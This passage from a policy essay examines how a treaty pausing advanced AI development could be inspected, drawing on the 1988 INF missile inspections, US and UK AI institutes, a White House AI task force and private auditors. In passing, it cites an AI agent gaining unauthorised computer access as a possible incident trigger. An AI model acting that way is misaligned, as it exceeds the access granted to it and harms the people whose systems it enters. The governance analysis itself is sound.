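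The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. He expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. These are mostly plans, and political support for them is uncertain. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that on 29 September, four days after the White House announced the dialogue, President Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

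Even a modest incident channel needs technical staff. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Triolo thinks the staff could work through existing institutions or new regulators. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce a few alarming calls, which senior officials could handle, while Triolo's could produce a steady stream of technical reports that someone would have to sort.

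Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in the same article that the summit's limited results may be about as much as the relationship allows at present. If so, direct verification is some way off. The most useful early sign will be who attends the meetings. If the two sides discuss testing models without anyone from the US center in the American delegation, the center will probably not get a role in anything more ambitious.

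But a serious weakness of a purely bilateral halt is that other countries could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join, and each would need its own office.

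Third countries could also help to settle disputes. Suppose American inspectors reported an illegal training run in Guizhou and China denied it. Other governments would have no particular reason to believe either side, especially if the evidence came from spying. A test by Singapore's institute, for example, would be more credible because Singapore has good relations with both countries. Some institutes would therefore still have a role, though not necessarily the American one.

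### The missile inspectors of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once built a system of mutual inspection without an international secretariat. On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country would send its own inspectors to the other's missile sites. Americans had very little practice at this; in 1987 the United States carried out just one inspection under an earlier agreement on military exercises, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, part of an official history.

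A ten-person military team under Brigadier General Eugene Daniel had to decide who should run the inspections. The obvious civilian candidate was the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised on treaties. It had 188 people and a budget of $29 million, compared with the Defense Department's 3.3 million people and $293 billion. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Daniel's team concluded that only the Defense Department could get an inspectorate ready by April 1988, when it expected the Senate to ratify the treaty. The arms control agency would probably have had to borrow defence staff for up to three years. The military chiefs also wanted to control the visits because they worried about Soviet inspectors walking around their bases. The Defense Department got the job over the objections of the State Department and the arms control agency.

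The Defense Nuclear Agency, already part of the Defense Department, might have taken on the inspections. Using it would have avoided having to find hundreds of people and build a new administration. But Daniel and other senior officers thought that inspectors inside another agency would struggle to get money and equipment. In January 1988 the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose a separate On-Site Inspection Agency.

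The On-Site Inspection Agency started work quickly. Reagan ordered its creation on 15 January, and its first director started on 1 February. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) records that 40 staff arrived a week later. They rehearsed with mock inspections in the United States and Europe before the treaty took effect, and on 1 July a team began work at Rechitsa in the Soviet Union, 168 days after Reagan's order. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the first international inspection of an American chemical company came three years after ratification.

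The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists how many inspections each side had made by June 1994. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent under a halt treaty.

| Type of inspection | By the US | By the Soviet Union, later Russia | Equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, to check the first declarations | 117 | 34 | Checking the first chip register |
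| Elimination, to watch the destruction of missiles | 137 | 109 | Watching the destruction of chips |
| Close-out, to confirm that a site has stopped its banned work | 100 | 27 | Checking an emptied data centre |
| Short-notice, with a yearly limit | 105 | 105 | Challenge inspections |
| Continuous monitoring of one factory | 290 | 279 | Resident inspectors at a data centre |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, the same as the MIRI draft's yearly limit on challenge inspections. It also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside the gates of one factory for up to 13 years. The Americans monitored a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviets a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles in total, and inspectors watched every elimination.

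An American president who wanted to enforce a halt quickly would find this precedent attractive. The US AI center looks even weaker than the arms control agency did. The agency's $29 million would be worth roughly $80 million today, while the center's budget is $10 million a year, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. If one employee costs $300,000 with overheads, the center's budget would pay for about 33 people, with nothing left for computers. Inspections at secret military computing sites would also worry generals at least as much as the Soviet visits did. Congress later found that placing the missile inspectors in the Defense Department had protected sensitive assets and been cost-effective, according to the statute published by Justia.

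The choice could also last for decades. The On-Site Inspection Agency grew from 40 people to more than 840 by the end of 1996 because presidents kept giving it new work, including inspecting tanks, artillery, strategic missiles and nuclear tests. An AI institute left out of the first agreement might never get another chance.

But the armed forces could supply the missile inspectors from their own ranks, which included Russian linguists, former attachés in Moscow, and officers who had served in units that operated the banned missiles. Even so, the agency was seriously understaffed within weeks, and its people worked 60 to 70 hours a week, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Setting Up An Agency*. The Pentagon has far fewer people who have trained large AI models. It could guard data centres and arrange flights to Guizhou, but it would have to borrow engineers to read training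 code.

Most of the missile sites were also government property, whereas most large groups of AI chips belong to companies. An 1878 American law restricts using the army to enforce domestic law, so soldiers could not simply search a warehouse in Ohio. The United States might sensibly use a defence agency for inspections abroad and at military sites, and a civilian regulator for companies at home. The regulator would still want advice from an AI institute.

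The bodies that Daniel's team passed over still had a role in the inspectorate. The arms control agency chose its principal deputy director, the State Department and the FBI chose two other deputies, and the Defense Nuclear Agency provided logistics. An AI institute that cannot lead the inspections could ask for a similar arrangement, with one of its engineers as deputy director for technical matters. It should ask while the planning team is still small. Daniel's team first met about a week before the treaty was signed, and the main decisions took less than two months.

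### What the loss of the word "safety" shows

The renamings of the British and American institutes are weaker evidence of a bypass than they first appear, because a new name does not remove the staff's ability to test models. The US center signed agreements with three more developers after "safety" was removed from its name, and the UK institute still studies whether people could keep control of advanced AI.

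The UK institute's change from "safety" to "security" may even help it play a role in a halt, because the offices most likely to enforce a treaty are used to working with intelligence agencies, and the institute now has more in common with them. Other governments could reasonably think the change narrowed the institute's public purpose and still trust it to count operations correctly.

The institutes' mandates matter more than their names. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 2025 statement directed the US center towards "demonstrable risks". That term fits a model that helps somebody attack a power station, because a tester can show it happening. But the main argument for a halt concerns a system that nobody has built and that may be too dangerous to build as a demonstration. A center that follows the statement closely might do excellent work on cyber-attacks without addressing whether development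 should stop.

The center's recent troubles are a better sign of where it is heading. According to La Nación, the center hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the center's parent body, is also serving as acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. At least one large developer, OpenAI, had by then asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

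Secrecy makes the center's role hard to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models a month earlier but had not published it. According to CNA, the center plays a part in the framework, so it could be doing more important work than before while outsiders see less of it. That secrecy would suit a body that advises on national security, but one that certifies chips to foreigners needs a reputation abroad, which unpublished work does not build.

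CNA also reports that, about six months before October, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. The three senior staff who are to move to the White House will report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the government makes AI decisions. The critics in La Nación's article fear that officials will alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

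Both could be right. An evaluator who works near the president's advisers is more likely to be consulted about a treaty, but the Chinese government would be less likely to accept that evaluator's figures as independent.

### The Super Intelligence Force

If the United States joined a halt treaty soon, the Super Intelligence Force would most likely be responsible for it, rather than the US center. President Trump announced the Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) prints his whole post, which does not name the US center. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel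 office. They report to the president and his chief of staff.

The group's membership would suit an agreement with China. Carter (2026) says in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. The group therefore includes the man who speaks for the US in its dialogue with China, the head of the intelligence agencies that would look for hidden chips, and a senior official from the department that inspected Soviet missiles.

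The Force's present job is much smaller. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force has 120 days to write a report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Counting from the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. According to media accounts of its charter, the Force will consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The incident channel with China would need such a requirement. However, Cybernews, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the Force will recommend improvements "under existing authorities", which suggests it does not plan to ask Congress for a regulator.

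At its first meeting in October, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists them as cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The center has expertise in all three. If the advisers draw on its evaluators, the center may become the Force's technical staff in practice. If they rely on companies and outside academics, the center will have missed an easy chance to show what it can do.

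The Force may not last, because Congress did not create it and a future president could quickly abolish it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy with congressional backing. A halt that lasted for decades would need a permanent office with a budget, and the Force's February report is the first place to look for who might be given one.

The emphasis on intelligence and defence could also narrow the range of issues considered. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, says in La Nación's article that the appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He worries that this will crowd out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Those concerns would be more serious under a treaty that let officials interview researchers, track property and search private buildings.

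### Private auditors

A government could also decide that companies should pay for their own checks. On 29 September 2026 six technology companies agreed to the White House accord, a voluntary pact that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. That month Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. RedState reports that Clayton told CNBC his group had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord.

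Private evaluators can hire quickly and pay better than the civil service. If they work inside a company for months, they may also learn more than a visiting official would. A finance minister may therefore be tempted to let them test the models and close the government's own team. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks in La Nación's article what government testing is for if the largest companies use internal teams or hire evaluators. The article also notes that AI companies can limit the evaluators' access and drop them, so the value of a company's pledge to embed them depends on the terms of the contract.

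A law can make outside checks on AI developers more dependable. Illinois has an audit law that gives these checks a legal basis, which the White House accord lacks. But Illinois cannot sign a halt treaty or deal with foreign inspectors, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A national audit law would be a stronger legal basis. Under a conditional pause treaty, it could cover some of the security and risk management checks that Scholefield and colleagues assign to private auditors.

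Treaties sometimes rely on private inspectors. Under the main convention on safety at sea, governments may let private classification societies, which are paid by shipowners, survey ships and issue certificates. In December 1999 the tanker Erika, which an Italian society had certified as seaworthy, broke in two off Brittany and polluted hundreds of kilometres of coast. French courts later convicted the society over the pollution. The system still handles a very large number of ships, partly because port officials can board a foreign ship and detain it if its certificate looks wrong.

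Auditors could do some of the routine work of a halt. Accounting firms already count stock in warehouses, and they could also count chips, compare serial numbers with purchase records and check electricity bills. Government inspectors would then repeat a random sample of the counts. The secretariat might welcome this at large commercial data centres, whose owners have shareholders and a lot to lose.

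Relying on auditors hired by the companies would fail where a halt is most vulnerable. A company that hides a cluster will not hire someone to audit it, and an auditor cannot enter a building by force or tap a smuggler's phone. China would not accept an auditing firm's word that Google had stopped training if Google was paying that firm. The auditors could inspect military computers only if the defence ministry invited them in.

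Private auditors also need government oversight. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, and in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. An AI institute could similarly check audit firms by giving them models with planted abilities, as in the proficiency tests for designated laboratories, and withdrawing its approval from firms that miss too many of those abilities. A government that closed its institute to save money would probably have to rebuild part of it to do this.

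If officials begin to accept a company's audit report in place of an evaluation they used to run themselves, private firms have started to replace the institute. Auditors are working for the institute, however, if it chooses them, sees the raw results and repeats some of the tests.

### Why governments might need the institutes anyway

Even the Defense Department had trouble finding enough inspectors. Congress found in a statute (GovInfo) that the INF Treaty was putting "severe stress" on personnel and that the next missile treaty might require more qualified people than the government had. It wanted a database of everyone with the right technical or language skills. A government preparing for a halt could begin with a similar list, and in most countries a large share of the names would come from the AI institute.

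Institutes also have things that their staff could not take to another job, such as secure places to test models, agreements with developers and records of past results. Suppose police find a powerful model on a hidden cluster, and the owner claims to have downloaded it before the treaty, which would make the model itself legal under the MIRI draft. An institute's records could help investigators decide whether it is an old model or the product of an illegal run. The developer of the old model could also help, but might be a suspect.

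An institute could prepare for this by collecting a hash of every important model before the treaty starts. The hashes would identify exact copies, but if somebody had trained a model further, investigators would have to compare the weights themselves. Two models with a common origin usually have very similar weights, while models from separate training runs do not. The institutes do not generally hold developers' weights now, and collecting them in one place would create a target for thieves. Each developer could instead keep a sealed copy that the institute can inspect under supervision.

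These are good reasons to keep the people and the records, but a government could keep both without keeping the institute. A new agency could hire the engineers, take over the test facilities and sign new agreements with the companies. The plan to move the center's senior officials to the White House shows how easily this can happen. Their expertise would become more useful to the president, but the center would be less useful without them.

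The institutes' knowledge of the companies would also lose value during a long halt. In the first year, it would be very useful to know which team at which developer had trained a particular model and whom to call about it. Five years later, many of those teams would have broken up, and the treaty's own inspectors would know the remaining data centres better than any of the institutes' evaluators.

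Britain would lose much more from a bypass than the United States would, because its institute has a bigger team and a much larger budget, and its armed forces could not spare thousands of specialists to do the work instead. The American government could replace the 30 or so people at its center within months if it paid well enough. The United States has the most chips to account for, and it is also the country that could most easily do without its institute.

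An institute that wants to be useful in a halt should secure its role before anyone signs a treaty. It could ask its government for a seat on the team that plans the inspectorate and offer to run a trial chip count at a friendly data centre. Legislation could also require inspectors to consult the institute before deciding whether a seized model is legal. It would be difficult to give this advisory role to anyone else in the first months, when most people who could recognise the model would still work for the company that trained it.
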